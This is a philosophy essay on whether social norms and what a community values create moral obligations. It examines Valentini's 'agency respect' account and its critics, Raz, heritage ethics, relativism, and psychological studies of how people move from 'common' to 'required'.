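### The temple, the barbecue and the red light

Valentini thinks the view fails in some cases, including the temple case. She would feel obliged to take off her shoes even if they had never touched the street, so hygiene isn't the reason. Keeping them on would endanger nobody and wouldn't be free-riding. She says she takes them off out of respect for the people whose norm it is.

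A deflationist could answer that a visitor enters the temple as a guest, and that hosts may set the terms of entry. This doesn't cover her example of queuing at bus stops, where nobody is the host. As an Italian living in Britain, she felt bound to queue because that was how the British wanted things done. But queuing also has a purpose apart from what the British want, since it gives the next seat to whoever has waited longest.

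Valentini's barbecue case is harder for the deflationist. You leave your grill and pans outside your tent and go off for the day. The Rossi family, camping nearby, use them for a feast, clean everything and put it back, and you never notice. The Rossis seem to have done something slightly wrong, but they have harmed nobody and disappointed no expectation. Morality doesn't seem to require the exact rule they broke either, because a campsite could just as well let anyone borrow things their owner isn't using. She concludes that the act is wrong because the actual norm forbids it.

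A deflationist might say that the Rossis took a small risk with your property, or that they benefited from people generally leaving each other's things alone, which keeps their own tent safe. We could rule out both replies by supposing that the grill is indestructible and that the Rossis own nothing worth borrowing. But each added assumption makes it harder to be sure that they did anything wrong.

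In a third case, Valentini's father-in-law, Jürgen, was driving through a German village late at night when a traffic light turned red. He stopped, although he could see that there was no car, pedestrian or speed camera in any direction. Valentini admits that this case gives her only weak support, because she expects many Germans to think he did the right thing and most southern Italians to attribute his stopping to German rigidity.

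She finds more support in George W. Bush's decision, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to let the National Security Agency monitor some communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Even if the monitoring was indispensable and happened only once, the president would still seem to owe citizens an explanation, even though a slightly different and equally acceptable law would have allowed it. That seems right, but presidents swear an oath to uphold the constitution, so a deflationist can explain the wrong as a broken promise.

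None of the cases is decisive, but together they make it reasonable to ask whether some familiar moral principle would give norms a little moral force of their own.

### Agency respect

Valentini finds such a principle in respect for persons. To respect someone, she argues, we have to do more than acknowledge that she can run her own life. We also have to take account of how she actually runs it, and especially of her commitments. A commitment in this sense is an intention that a person holds firmly enough for it to give her life some direction. Meaning to pick up an umbrella on the way out doesn't count, but following a religion does. People make some commitments in a moment of decision and grow into others over years. Valentini calls respect for them *agency respect*, and uses it in an argument about norms:

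1. We have a pro tanto obligation to respect other people's commitments, provided that the commitments are authentic and morally permissible and that respecting them isn't too costly for us.
2. A social norm exists because enough people are committed to its serving as a standard of behaviour.
3. So someone who breaks the norm fails to respect the commitments of the people who support it.
4. So we have a pro tanto obligation to follow the norm, on the same conditions.

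The argument's first premise is explicitly moral, so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". It also doesn't need Gilbert's joint commitments, because each supporter's own commitment is enough. It can apply to a tourist because none of its premises refer to membership.

The conditions exclude many commitments. A slave may firmly intend to satisfy his master's every wish, but slavery has probably produced that intention, so it isn't an authentic expression of who he is. Valentini suggests asking whether people would keep supporting a norm if they reflected on it and faced no penalty for breaking it. She expects that people who support queuing or think it wrong to swear in sacred places would.

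People have a duty to respect a commitment only if it is also morally permissible. A baker has no duty to let a racist apprentice refuse to serve customers from ethnic minorities, and a person from a low caste has no duty to avoid touching people from higher ones. The duty also depends on how much it demands of people. Nobody has to give up half their time to help a friend build a house, because they would have too little left for their own commitments.

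Even when a commitment meets all of these conditions, the obligation to respect it is only pro tanto, and it is stronger the more central the commitment is to the people who have it. Religious commitments usually matter more to people's sense of who they are than loyalty to a football team does, so we should usually go further to accommodate them.

### Pasta and cars

Many Italians eat pasta for lunch or dinner, but nobody scolds an Italian who has rice. Valentini calls this a mere habit. Nobody intends eating pasta as a standard for everyone, so a visitor who orders risotto isn't failing to respect anyone's commitment.

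The love of cars in the imagined town involves commitments, since some residents have given their weekends to one engine for twenty years. The first line of the argument covers these commitments even though the town has no norm about owning cars. Valentini's examples show what respecting them might require. She thinks we should be willing to move a meeting by an hour so that a colleague can go to church, and that we shouldn't ask someone who is committed to honesty to lie for us. Similarly, the bus rider might owe it to her neighbours to move her street party so that it doesn't clash with their rally.

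That falls short of a duty to buy a car. The enthusiasts are committed to restoring and driving their own cars, and she respects that by not getting in their way. Some of them may also be committed to everyone's owning one. Valentini considers a similar case, in which believers are committed to converting everybody to their religion, and says that this gives the rest of us no duty to convert, because any claim on us would conflict with our freedom of religion. Choosing how to travel is a less important freedom, but if the town adopted a norm of owning cars, the expense would probably still be too high for agency respect to require it.

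Only some of the people who follow a norm count as its supporters. A tourist who takes off her shoes purely out of respect for the worshippers doesn't count, because her reason has nothing to do with the value of the norm or the religion. So if every worshipper had privately stopped caring about the norm and took off their shoes only for the sake of the other worshippers, a tourist would have no commitment to respect. A group can get close to this position without noticing, as Princeton students did when they overestimated one another's enthusiasm for drinking.

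### Doubts about a duty to honour convictions

Valentini set out her view at length in *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), and the journal *Analyse & Kritik* published a symposium on it the following year. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that the basic duty exists. Her example is a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing nothing but the national flag, and has put leaflets through everyone's door saying he would like passers-by to stand to attention. His cause is permissible, his conviction is authentic, and standing still for a moment would barely inconvenience her. Nieswandt thinks she has not even a weak duty to do it. If she had any reason to stand still, it would more plausibly be that doing so would make him happy.

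A supporter of agency respect might reply that the neighbour, like the believers who want to convert everyone, may follow his conviction but may not enlist other people in it. Yet supporters of a queuing norm also want to govern what strangers do, and Valentini thinks strangers should go along with them. The difference may be that people at a bus stop need some way to decide who gets on first, while nobody needs a rule about saluting the neighbour. But then strangers should queue partly because people need such an arrangement, as a deflationist would say.

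Nieswandt agrees with Valentini that social conventions can create duties that private wishes can't. She objects that agency respect doesn't explain this, because one person's conviction deserves as much respect as a conviction that is part of a custom. She argues instead that duties don't depend on what other people think or feel. A customer has to pay for the groceries he ordered because of the practice of buying and selling, whatever the grocer feels.

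She also argues that the conditions are too vague to guide anyone. Suppose the baker's apprentice is committed to sustainability and won't serve customers who arrive with plastic bags. Her commitment seems permissible, but perhaps imposing it on customers isn't. The lost sales may be too costly for the baker, unless other apprentices could serve those customers. Nieswandt can reach either verdict. The verdict on the racist apprentice is clear, but she thinks that is because we already believe in racial equality, and agency respect adds nothing to it.

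According to Nieswandt, Valentini's book calls this openness "a feature, not a bug", because people with different moral views can all accept that respect for agency gives norms their force. Vague conditions aren't unusual in ethics. A promise made under duress isn't binding, for example, and it can be hard to say what counts as duress. But Nieswandt's point about the racist apprentice means that anyone who defends "we value it, so you must" in this way first has to show that what the community wants is morally permissible, and they can't show this by repeating that the community wants it.

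### Whether the obligations are too weak

Valentini wants to show that people can be obligated to do something because a norm requires it, whatever the norm requires. Philosophers call such an obligation *content-independent*. If a father tells his daughter to eat her peas, and she ought to because he said so, she would have had the same reason to go to bed if he had told her to do that. According to Wang's (2024) review of her book, *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms*, Valentini allows that the merits of a norm can also give us reasons to follow it, but holds that agency respect accounts for all the content-independent moral force that norms have. In its bare form, the community argument is also meant to establish content-independent obligations, since it is supposed to work for anything a community values.

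Klosko (2024), in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, admires how much of this Valentini achieves, but finds the resulting obligations "strikingly weak". A state may take a large part of someone's income or send him to war, but agency respect binds us only when the burden is modest. Klosko also doubts that people think about the law the way she describes. Someone who wonders why she should pay a tax is much more likely to think about roads and hospitals than about her fellow citizens' commitment to paying taxes. He suspects that Valentini's examples mislead because they describe a norm from the point of view of an outsider who can't see what it is for. Klosko, who comes from New York, found queuing useful and civilised when he lived in Britain.

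He defends a modified deflationary view, which he thinks can account for Jürgen at the red light. Morality requires us to respect property and drive safely, but it leaves many details open, and people disagree about them. Somebody has to settle them, and in a modern society the state does. We then have to follow its rulings even when we would have chosen differently, because letting everyone rely on their own judgement would defeat the purpose. Because he is used to deferring in this way, a driver at an empty junction may feel that he should stop. On this view, the obligation comes entirely from the underlying moral reasons, and the law only specifies what they require.

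Valentini concedes much of the charge. In a passage of her book that Klosko quotes, she calls the obligation to obey the law "potentially rather weak" and no different in kind from the obligation to queue. She thinks other philosophers find it weightier because they quietly add independent reasons, such as the wrongness of assault.

Both sides seem partly right. Weak obligations are a problem for a theory of the state, but they are roughly what we would expect visitors to a temple to have, since there is no state ruling to defer to. Weak obligations don't support large demands made in the name of a community's values. If agency respect can't by itself require a costly tax, it can't require the daughter to spend three years at university because her family cares about education.

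### Whether every social "ought" is a moral one

Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, questions whether breaking a social norm must be a moral matter. Adams, an American philosopher, kept jaywalking while living in Germany. Bystanders made barbed comments, and Adams thinks they were entitled to, because the jaywalking broke a real social norm. But Adams doesn't think it wronged them. It may just have been impolite. Someone who jumps a queue in England is certainly a jerk, but that doesn't settle whether he violates anyone's moral rights.

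Adams shows how quickly wrongs multiply on Valentini's account. Suppose Adams steals a pen from a colleague called Sam. The theft violates Sam's property rights and fails to respect every fellow citizen who supports the law of property. If the country is part of a just international order, the theft also fails to respect everyone in the world who supports that order, and so wrongs billions of people.

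This would be alarming if small wrongs added up. Suppose that breaking a norm wronged each of its supporters by one unit. Jaywalking in a country with 50 million supporters of the traffic rules would then be a thousand times worse than desecrating a shrine that 50,000 people hold sacred. Even if the desecration wronged each of those people by a hundred units, jaywalking would still be ten times worse. Valentini can avoid this result by keeping her claim that the strength of an obligation depends on how central the commitment is to people's lives, and denying that it grows in proportion to the number of supporters. But she would then have to explain how much the number does matter, since a norm needs a certain number of supporters to exist.

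Her book covers only norms whose violation provokes moral reactions such as blame, resentment and guilt. Adams replies that these reactions aren't a reliable sign of a moral wrong, because people also feel guilt and resentment over purely social failings. If Adams is right, a community can truthfully tell a newcomer that she "must" do something, and rebuke her when she doesn't, even though she has done nothing morally wrong.

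Another objection in the symposium is that Valentini's account of norms is too narrow. It covers standards of behaviour, such as queuing, but not standards of excellence, such as what makes someone a good host or a good mother. People can feel deeply ashamed of falling short of standards of excellence, and others judge them for it, yet it isn't clear what it would mean to owe it to one's neighbours to be an excellent host. This omission matters for the community argument because much of what communities value consists of such standards. The car-loving town surely has ideas about what makes a good restorer, and someone can fall short of them without breaking any rule.

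Valentini (2024) responds to these criticisms later in the same volume, in *Response to My Critics*, and discusses what a norm is and whether the force of social norms is mainly moral. The disagreement with Adams is partly about where morality ends, so Valentini and Adams may agree about how to behave at a bus stop but disagree about whether to call it a moral requirement.

### Respecting a thing and engaging with it

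Agency respect concerns what we owe to people who care about something, whereas Joseph Raz's account concerns what we owe to the valuable thing itself. In a review of *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Harcourt (2002) explains that, for Raz, we are required to respect whatever is valuable, while engaging with it makes sense but is not required.

Raz holds that we respect a valuable thing by acknowledging its value in how we think and talk about it, and by not destroying it. Engaging with it means responding in a way that suits its particular value, such as listening to music, climbing a mountain or spending time with a friend. Someone who has no ear for Bach can still respect the cantatas by not sneering at them and not burning the last surviving score.

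The distinction helps Raz explain how people with very different lives can all be right. According to Harcourt, rivalry arises when values compete for our engagement. A contemplative monk and a trial lawyer can't easily live each other's lives, and each may even find the other's repellent. But neither has to engage with what the other values, so their rivalry is no reason to doubt that both ways of life are valuable.

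Raz and Valentini give the same answer in many cases, because people often care about things that deserve it. They differ when people cherish something worthless, or when something valuable has no admirers. Suppose a village treasures a saint's finger bone that is really a chicken bone. On Raz's account, a visitor has no reason to protect the bone for its own sake, but Valentini's principle of agency respect implies that she shouldn't throw it away. Or suppose a hermit finds a valuable cave painting that nobody else knows about. He would disrespect no one's commitments by scraping it off the wall, but if Raz is right, he still has a reason not to.

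### Heritage and the Buddhas of Bamiyan

A thing may matter well beyond the group that made it without giving every human being a reason to cherish it. Erich Hatala Matthes, a philosopher who works on the ethics of heritage, argues in *Impersonal Value, Universal Value, and the Scope of Cultural Heritage* (2015) that value need not be either personal to some people or universal. So even if a great monument belongs to everyone, as people often say, it doesn't follow that everyone must care about it. Nor does this follow from the preamble to the 1954 Hague Convention, a treaty that protects cultural property in wartime, which declares that damage to any people's cultural property is damage to the heritage of all mankind.

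In March 2001 the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, blew up two giant Buddhas carved into a cliff at Bamiyan about fourteen centuries earlier. The taller was about 55 metres high. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, had ordered their protection in 1999 but now condemned them as idols. Diplomats and Muslim scholars from several countries pleaded with him to spare them. A Taliban envoy said the decision came from anger at foreigners who offered money for statues while Afghan children were starving.

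Hardly any Buddhists lived in Afghanistan by then, so the statues had no local community of worshippers. But the Hazara, the mostly Shia Muslim people of the valley, told stories in which the two figures were lovers, and millions of Buddhists in other countries revered them. Agency respect therefore counted against destroying them. It is less clear that this principle bound Mullah Omar, since Valentini holds that it doesn't require people to act against their deepest religious convictions. If he sincerely believed that leaving the idols standing was a grave sin, he might have been exempt. A defender of agency respect could reply that he had no right to impose his religion on the whole country's monuments. That is a good reply, but it relies on a principle of religious freedom that would apply even if few people had cared about the statues.

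Raz's account gives a firmer answer. If the Buddhas were valuable, everyone had a reason not to destroy them, including people who hated them. A believer who thought them evil would deny that they were valuable, and we would then have to argue with him about the statues and his theology, because the number of people who admired them wouldn't settle the question. The envoy's remark about starving children, if accurate, is a fair complaint about how foreigners spent their money, but it doesn't justify blowing up the statues, because leaving them alone would have taken no food from anyone.

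Respect also didn't require an ordinary Afghan, such as a farmer in the valley, to study Buddhist art, give up his wages for repairs or feel proud when visitors came. If preserving the statues had been expensive, it would have been unfair to make him pay just because the rest of the world admired them.

### "It is our culture"

Members of a community sometimes hear that they must keep up a practice because it is their culture. In *Cultural Identity and Civic Responsibility* (2000), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that this misrepresents how people live by a culture's norms, because those norms come with reasons. A woman who keeps a fast may do so because she thinks God commands it, or because hunger reminds her of the poor. If her nephew asks why he should fast, "because it's our culture" leaves out her reasons for fasting.

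Waldron also argues that when people with different customs have to live under one law, each group needs to explain its customs in public debate in a way that others can assess. Someone who presents a custom as part of his identity makes disagreement feel like a personal attack and makes compromise hard.

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political theorist Brian Barry argues that a practice's being part of a culture is no reason to do anything, since some cultures are admirable and others are vile. He applies this to exemptions from the law, such as the one that lets Sikhs who wear turbans ride motorcycles without a helmet in Britain. In most such cases, he argues, either the law is important enough to apply to everybody, or the case against it is strong enough to repeal it for everybody.

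Barry seems right about what justifies a practice, but he puts too little weight on what the practice means to people. A Sikh who says that the turban is central to his life gives the rest of us a reason to try to accommodate him, just as a colleague's faith is a reason to move a meeting. This is a reason even for someone who sees no value in turbans, though it may not be sufficient, since head injuries are expensive to treat and other people pay for the treatment.

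The same remark is a much weaker reason when a Sikh father says it to a son who wants to cut his hair. The father is asking the son to live by the commitment, which is much harder than accommodating it. The son has commitments too, and they deserve as much respect as his father's. He may owe his father a serious conversation and some tact about when and how he cuts his hair. Whether he ought to keep it long depends on whether the religious reasons for doing so are good, and his father would presumably agree.

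A dissenter may also think a norm is wrong. On Valentini's view, the dissenter does not have to obey impermissible norms, such as the rules of slavery. When a norm is merely foolish, she may have to follow it while she argues against it. Someone who thinks bus passengers should board in order of age can write to the council, but she should queue in the meantime.

### Relativism and tolerance

Many people think moral relativism proves that nobody may criticise another culture's values. The American Anthropological Association's 1947 statement on human rights is a famous example. Melville Herskovits, its main author, wanted to protect colonised peoples from Europeans who treated their own standards as universal. The statement argued that respecting individuals requires respecting the cultures they grow up in, because people realise their personalities through their culture.

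The statement soon met an obvious difficulty, because some cultures value conquest. It suggested that where governments oppress their citizens or conquer weaker peoples, underlying cultural values might lead the people of those states to see what their governments were doing. This assumes that those values are peaceful. In a reply the next year, the anthropologist Julian Steward pointed out that we must either tolerate everything, including intolerance, or fight intolerance wherever we find it. The association adopted a declaration in support of human rights in 1999.

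The British philosopher Bernard Williams explained the underlying mistake in *Morality* (1972). He took the popular form of relativism to combine three claims:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. What is right for a society depends on what helps that society to function.
3. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third claim applies to people in every society, so "wrong" in that claim can't mean "wrong for a given society". Anyone who accepts the first claim has to give up the third, or restate it as a claim about what is wrong for our society. Some societies have also thrived on interfering with others. If an empire's code praises conquest, and conquest helps the empire function, the first two claims imply that conquest is right for the empire.

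A careful relativist, such as Park, can accept all this. David Wong argues in *Moral Relativity* (1984) that relativism can support tolerance if we add the principle that we shouldn't interfere with people in ways we couldn't justify to them. If their morality is as well founded as ours, we will often be unable to justify interfering. The argument works, but only for people who accept the added principle, which doesn't follow from relativism.

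Some good reasons for tolerance also don't depend on relativism. Outsiders often misunderstand what they condemn, and armies sent to reform a society have tended to make things worse. Respect for people's agency is another reason, since their permissible commitments deserve some deference even when we think they are mistaken. Outsiders can still criticise. For example, a visitor can take off her shoes at the temple door and still tell her hosts that they ought to let in people of every caste.

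## Common errors in moving from what is valued to what is required

People often argue as though whatever a community values is required of its members, though few would defend that principle once they saw what it implies about cars. Psychologists have run experiments on how people tell moral rules from customs, and how they come to think that what is usual in a group is also right. These experiments help explain why the argument is tempting.

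"We value it, so you must" fails because it lacks a principle linking what is valued to what is required, and the obvious principle gives false results. It would fail even if nobody found it tempting. The experiments don't show that the argument is invalid, because a belief can be true even if it has a poor source. A woman might believe that a mushroom is poisonous only because her brother once frightened her with it, and the mushroom may still be poisonous. But the experiments do suggest where we are likely to go wrong and what to ask when somebody argues this way.

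### Taking a custom for a moral rule

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that small children see all rules alike, as things adults punish you for breaking. From the 1970s his former student Elliot Turiel tested this by telling children about minor misdeeds and asking whether each would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or at another time. He also asked them why it was wrong.

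According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on this research, most children gave very different answers about two kinds of misdeed by the age of four. They said that hitting and stealing would be wrong whatever the teacher said, usually explaining that somebody gets hurt. They said that chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name was wrong only if a rule forbade it. In an exchange that Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, takes from Turiel, a five-year-old boy says that hitting would be wrong even in a school that allowed it, but that a child could go naked on a warm day if the rules let him. The literature is now large. Yoo and Smetana (2022), in *Distinctions between moral and conventional judgments from early to middle childhood*, combined 95 results from 18 studies of 2,707 children.

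Adults can blur a distinction that the five-year-old drew easily, because they use the same "must" for both kinds of rule. "You must help with the fair, it's what we do here" sounds a lot like "you must pay back what you borrowed". To separate them, we can ask Turiel's question: *would it still be wrong if everyone here stopped minding?* Keeping the borrowed money would be. If staying away from the fair wouldn't, the speaker has described a custom, and needs a further reason, such as a promise, to turn it into a duty. (Southwood's account of moral judgements, on which they don't rest on any practice, leads to much the same question.)

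Asking whether an act would be wrong even if everybody allowed it shows how a speaker thinks of a rule, not whether the rule is right. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, explains that "moral" can mean the opposite of "immoral" or the opposite of "non-moral", as when we ask whether a rule about queuing is a moral rule or just etiquette. A duellist might sincerely say that refusing a challenge would be wrong even if everybody allowed it. He would be treating the duelling code as morality, but he could still be mistaken about what he ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists in this field sometimes miss this difference and write as if showing that a judgement is a moral one also showed that it is true.

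### Taking offence for wrongness

Turiel thought people treat a rule as moral only when it concerns harm, justice or rights. Haidt, Koller and Dias tested this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993) with stories about acts that are offensive but seem to hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In a third, which only the adults heard, a man buys a dead chicken, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.

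Interviewers spoke with 360 people in Recife and Porto Alegre, Brazil, and in Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed thirty people from each of four groups, which were richer adults, poorer adults, richer children and poorer children. After each story they asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the interviewee, whether someone should stop or punish it, and whether it would be all right for one country to have the custom and another not.

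The richer adults, who were university students, mostly thought countries could differ. On average they called the custom bad in 26 per cent of the offensive stories in Recife, 29 per cent in Porto Alegre and 14 per cent in Philadelphia. Among the poorer adults the figures were 70, 64 and 63 per cent, so social class mattered much more than country. People named a victim other than the person acting in only 13 per cent of cases. The gap between the classes remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only cases in which a participant had said the act was harmless but would bother them.

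Turiel's colleagues object to the question about punishment, since people punish breaches of custom too. The study's figures support them. Sixty per cent of the adults would stop or punish a boy who wore ordinary clothes to a school with a uniform, but only 17 per cent thought it a bad custom for a country to allow this. Haidt and his colleagues also never asked whether permission would make the acts acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues asked this and found that many people who called such acts harmless still thought them wrong whatever the authorities said.

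People sometimes see harm that a researcher has overlooked. The philosopher Shaun Nichols told people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Many said this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, and Nichols thought disgust explained their answers. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the guest's behaviour affected anyone badly, 71 per cent said it did, presumably because they were thinking of the other people at the table.

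This error usually takes the form "that's an insult to everything we care about, so it's wrong". We can test this argument by asking who the act hurts or whose claim it violates. There may be a good answer. For example, someone who burns a flag at a soldier's funeral hurts the family. A supporter of agency respect could also say that the woman who uses a flag as cleaning rags slights people who revere it, although they never find out. But if the speaker can only repeat that the act is disgusting, we have learned how strongly the community feels and still need a reason to think the act wrong.

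### Thinking that permission settles the matter

The opposite mistake is to think that an act is all right because the group allows it. Most early studies used playground harms, such as pushing a child off a swing. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) surveyed 1,635 adults online about a wider range of harms. Each person read one pair of stories, which in most cases differed only in whether an authority had allowed or forbidden the act. The table gives the percentage who said the act was OK.

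| Act | When allowed | When forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing trainee commandos in mock interrogations | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

The passage of time had a similar effect. Many people thought it was OK for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, when whipping was common practice, but not in 2004. 11 per cent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, against 7 per cent for the American South.

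These results are a problem for the claim that people always treat harm as wrong regardless of permission, though it is less clear how serious a problem. In four of the six rows, most people rejected the act even when it was allowed. *Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* also points out that the spanked pupil, the whipped sailor and the abused prisoner have all done something wrong, so the harm looks like punishment. People may reasonably think that authority can give someone the right to punish, but not the right to hurt an innocent person. The commandos, who are training for an elite unit, may have agreed to rough treatment. Stich, Fessler and Kelly answer a later set of critics in *On the Morality of Harm*.

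This error usually takes the form "It was perfectly acceptable at the time." That may be a good excuse for a person, since we tend to blame people less for doing what everybody around them thought was fine, but it is a much worse defence of the act. We can ask what the permission changes for the person on the receiving end. Sometimes it changes a lot. A boxer who agrees to a match isn't the victim of an assault. But five lashes hurt just as much in a navy that approves of them, and the slaves of ancient Rome didn't agree to anything.

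Psychologists still disagree about whether Turiel's questions pick out a special kind of judgement. Sackris thinks we should give up the idea. He accepts that people regard some rules as more important than others, but thinks this depends more on the context than on what the rule is about. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed 62 four-year-olds short videos of children behaving badly. As Turiel would expect, they thought that hitting or tearing up someone's picture was worse than wearing pyjamas to school. But they rated taking more than your share of the chalk about as leniently as wearing pyjamas, even when both children in the video had done equal work to fetch it. Yucel and colleagues also asked thirty of the children whether the teacher's permission would make the bad acts okay, and their answers did not clearly differ between the moral and conventional cases. This doesn't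 overturn decades of results, because the group was small and very young, and heard the question only about acts they had already called bad. But it does suggest that Turiel's question works better for adults examining an argument than for detecting a separate moral faculty.

### Expecting members to be typical

Children often go straight from what a group does to what each member should do. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as the toys they played with. They showed children and adults a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad for the Hibble to act differently from other Hibbles. Their disapproval weakened with age, and adults did not share it.

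*Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* found the same tendency among children in mainland China, although its strength differed. In *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021) ran three further studies, with 303 children and adults, to test whether people also expect members of a group to share its beliefs.

The children may not have been making moral judgements. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a study of 747 children and adults, children between 4 and 9 also said that it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind. Animals don't have duties about what to eat. Perhaps the children meant "wrong" in the sense that there is something wrong with a cat that barks. If so, they were saying that the Hibble was a defective Hibble, not that he had wronged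 anybody.

Adults avoid this mistake when asked about Hibbles, but they talk in a similar way about groups they belong to. Someone who says "You're from round here, so how can you not like cars?" treats what is typical of residents as a standard for all of them. Saying "No real farmer would sell his land" applies the same reasoning to a profession, and pressures the farmer by suggesting that if he sells, he will no longer be one of us.

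When someone infers that a thing is required because a community values it, a good reply is to ask what goes wrong, and for whom, if one member is different. If a lifeguard can't swim, people may drown. If a resident of a town that loves cars prefers the bus, she is just unusual. The question also helps with cases in the middle. If a member of a small choir never sings, the other singers have to cover the part, so that member is more than just unusual.

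### Thinking that what is common is right

People also tend to think better of behaviour that is common. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review of research on how people learn and follow norms, describes a survey of adults from 30 European countries about questionable behaviour, such as casual sex or paying cash to avoid tax. Respondents tended to find a behaviour more justifiable the more common they thought it was.

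This correlation could have another explanation, since a man who sees nothing wrong with dodging tax may assume that everybody else dodges it too. To avoid this problem, Björn Lindström and colleagues (2018) controlled how common the behaviour was. In nine experiments, they showed people groups in which selfish or generous choices were either common or rare. People judged both kinds of choice to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common. The researchers called this mental shortcut the "common is moral" heuristic. In their computer simulations of people who used it, norms stayed stable for a long time and then changed suddenly.

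The result for selfish choices is more worrying. A generous act might become a little better when others join in, for instance because they achieve something together. But it is hard to see how keeping money you could have shared becomes more moral because your neighbours keep theirs too.

One error is to defend a practice by saying that everybody here does it. We can test this defense by asking whether the practice would be all right if only one person did it. If a single plumber who took cash to avoid tax would be cheating, a town full of such plumbers is cheating on a larger scale. Numbers do sometimes matter, as with driving on the left or avoiding a poisoned well, but then the speaker can give another reason, such as the oncoming traffic or the arsenic.

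People can also mistake advice for a rule. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) discusses how a learner interprets an unfamiliar instruction such as "Don't dax!" It might be a warning, like "Don't approach rattlesnakes", or a rule, like "Don't hit your brother". A learner who tends to interpret instructions as rules will conclude that daxing is forbidden, and may teach others that it is. In the car-loving town, for example, a grandfather who once lost money on a sale might tell his family never to sell a car in winter, and two generations later his descendants might feel vaguely guilty about doing so. They could settle the matter by asking what the advice was for, if anyone still remembers.

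### Finding a reason where there was an accident

Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Bias in Explanation Underlies "Is"-to-"Ought" Inferences*, think that what is usual seems right partly because of how we explain things. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us think first of the roses, which are beautiful and smell nice. We are much less likely to think of the flower trade, which needed something it could import in bulk in February. If the custom seems to follow from the nature of roses, we struggle to imagine a different one and readily conclude that people *ought* to give roses.

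They tested the idea in five studies. In one, 122 American adults read neutral reports about common habits, such as eating pizza, watching football or driving to work, and said whether it was good, or as it should be, that so many people had the habit. They also rated explanations like "we drink orange juice for breakfast because of something about orange juice". Those who liked such explanations more also tended to approve more of the habits, with a correlation of 0.30. Education, intelligence and political views did not account for the link.

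A further study of 112 adults compared common behaviour with uncommon behaviour, to check that people weren't just agreeing with everything. The more people liked such explanations, the more they approved of the common behaviour, but not of the uncommon behaviour. Tworek and Cimpian got the same result in a preregistered repeat with 168 new people. Among 80 children aged 4 to 7, the correlation was stronger, at 0.45.

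Correlations don't show that the explanations *cause* the approval, so the last two studies were designed to change how people explained things. About half of 267 adults read statements attributing customs to history or marketing, for example that we give flowers because florists advertise well. They then approved of common habits slightly less than the others did (5.45 against 5.78 on a nine-point scale). In the final study, 48 children heard either that brides wear white because white is really bright, or because an important queen once did and others copied her. Facts explained historically seemed less like the way things should be (0.66 against 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1).

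These effects are modest. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in how people explain things account for about 9 per cent of the differences in their approval. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used behaviour that differed less sharply in how common it was. People can also think it good that many Americans drive to work without thinking that any of them has a duty to drive, so the studies mostly show how people get from thinking something is common to thinking it is good, which is only part of the way to thinking it is required.

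In conversation, this error tends to begin with "of course", as in "Of course people here have cars. A car is freedom." We can expose it by asking how having a car became usual and whether things could easily have gone another way. Perhaps a factory opened in the town in the 1920s and sold its workers cars at a discount. If the factory had made pianos, people might now say that a piano is the heart of a home.

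A custom that began by accident can still be worthwhile. Roses are pleasant to receive whatever the florists' motives were, and the town's restorers may have created a real art, as Raz would say, even if it began because of a staff discount. Learning the history only takes away the feeling that things had to be this way. We can then look at the reasons for and against the custom as it is now.

### Going easy on what we love

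Shared valuing can also make people excuse things. Ian Walker, Alan Tapp and Adrian Davis (2023) studied this for driving. They randomly gave each person in a representative sample of 2,157 British adults one of two sets of statements, which differed only in a few words that changed the subject from driving to something else. Seventy-five per cent agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes, but only 17 per cent agreed when the statement was about driving and car fumes.

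Walker and his colleagues call this bias *motonormativity*, meaning that people take driving so much for granted that they don't apply their ordinary standards to it. In 2025 Walker and Marco te Brömmelstroet extended the research to the United States and the Netherlands, and linked the bias to people's surroundings as well as their own opinions.

The two statements are arguably not parallel. A town could give up smoking in the street with little hardship, but if nobody drove there, some people couldn't get to work and the shops would run out of food. It is therefore reasonable to tolerate more fumes from cars than from cigarettes, and part of the gap of 58 percentage points may come from people taking this into account. But many car journeys are short and have little to do with work or food, and agreeing with the statement about driving didn't commit anyone to banning ambulances. We can't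 tell from the experiment how much of the gap is bias, but it does show that people who firmly accept a principle about fumes may not apply it to something their society is built around.

People who love a thing help to write their community's moral code, and they may leave out rules that would be inconvenient for it. A car-loving town might have strict rules about bonfires but none about leaving an engine running outside the school. On a simple relativist view, the community's code settles what its members must do, so parents who leave their engines running there do nothing wrong.

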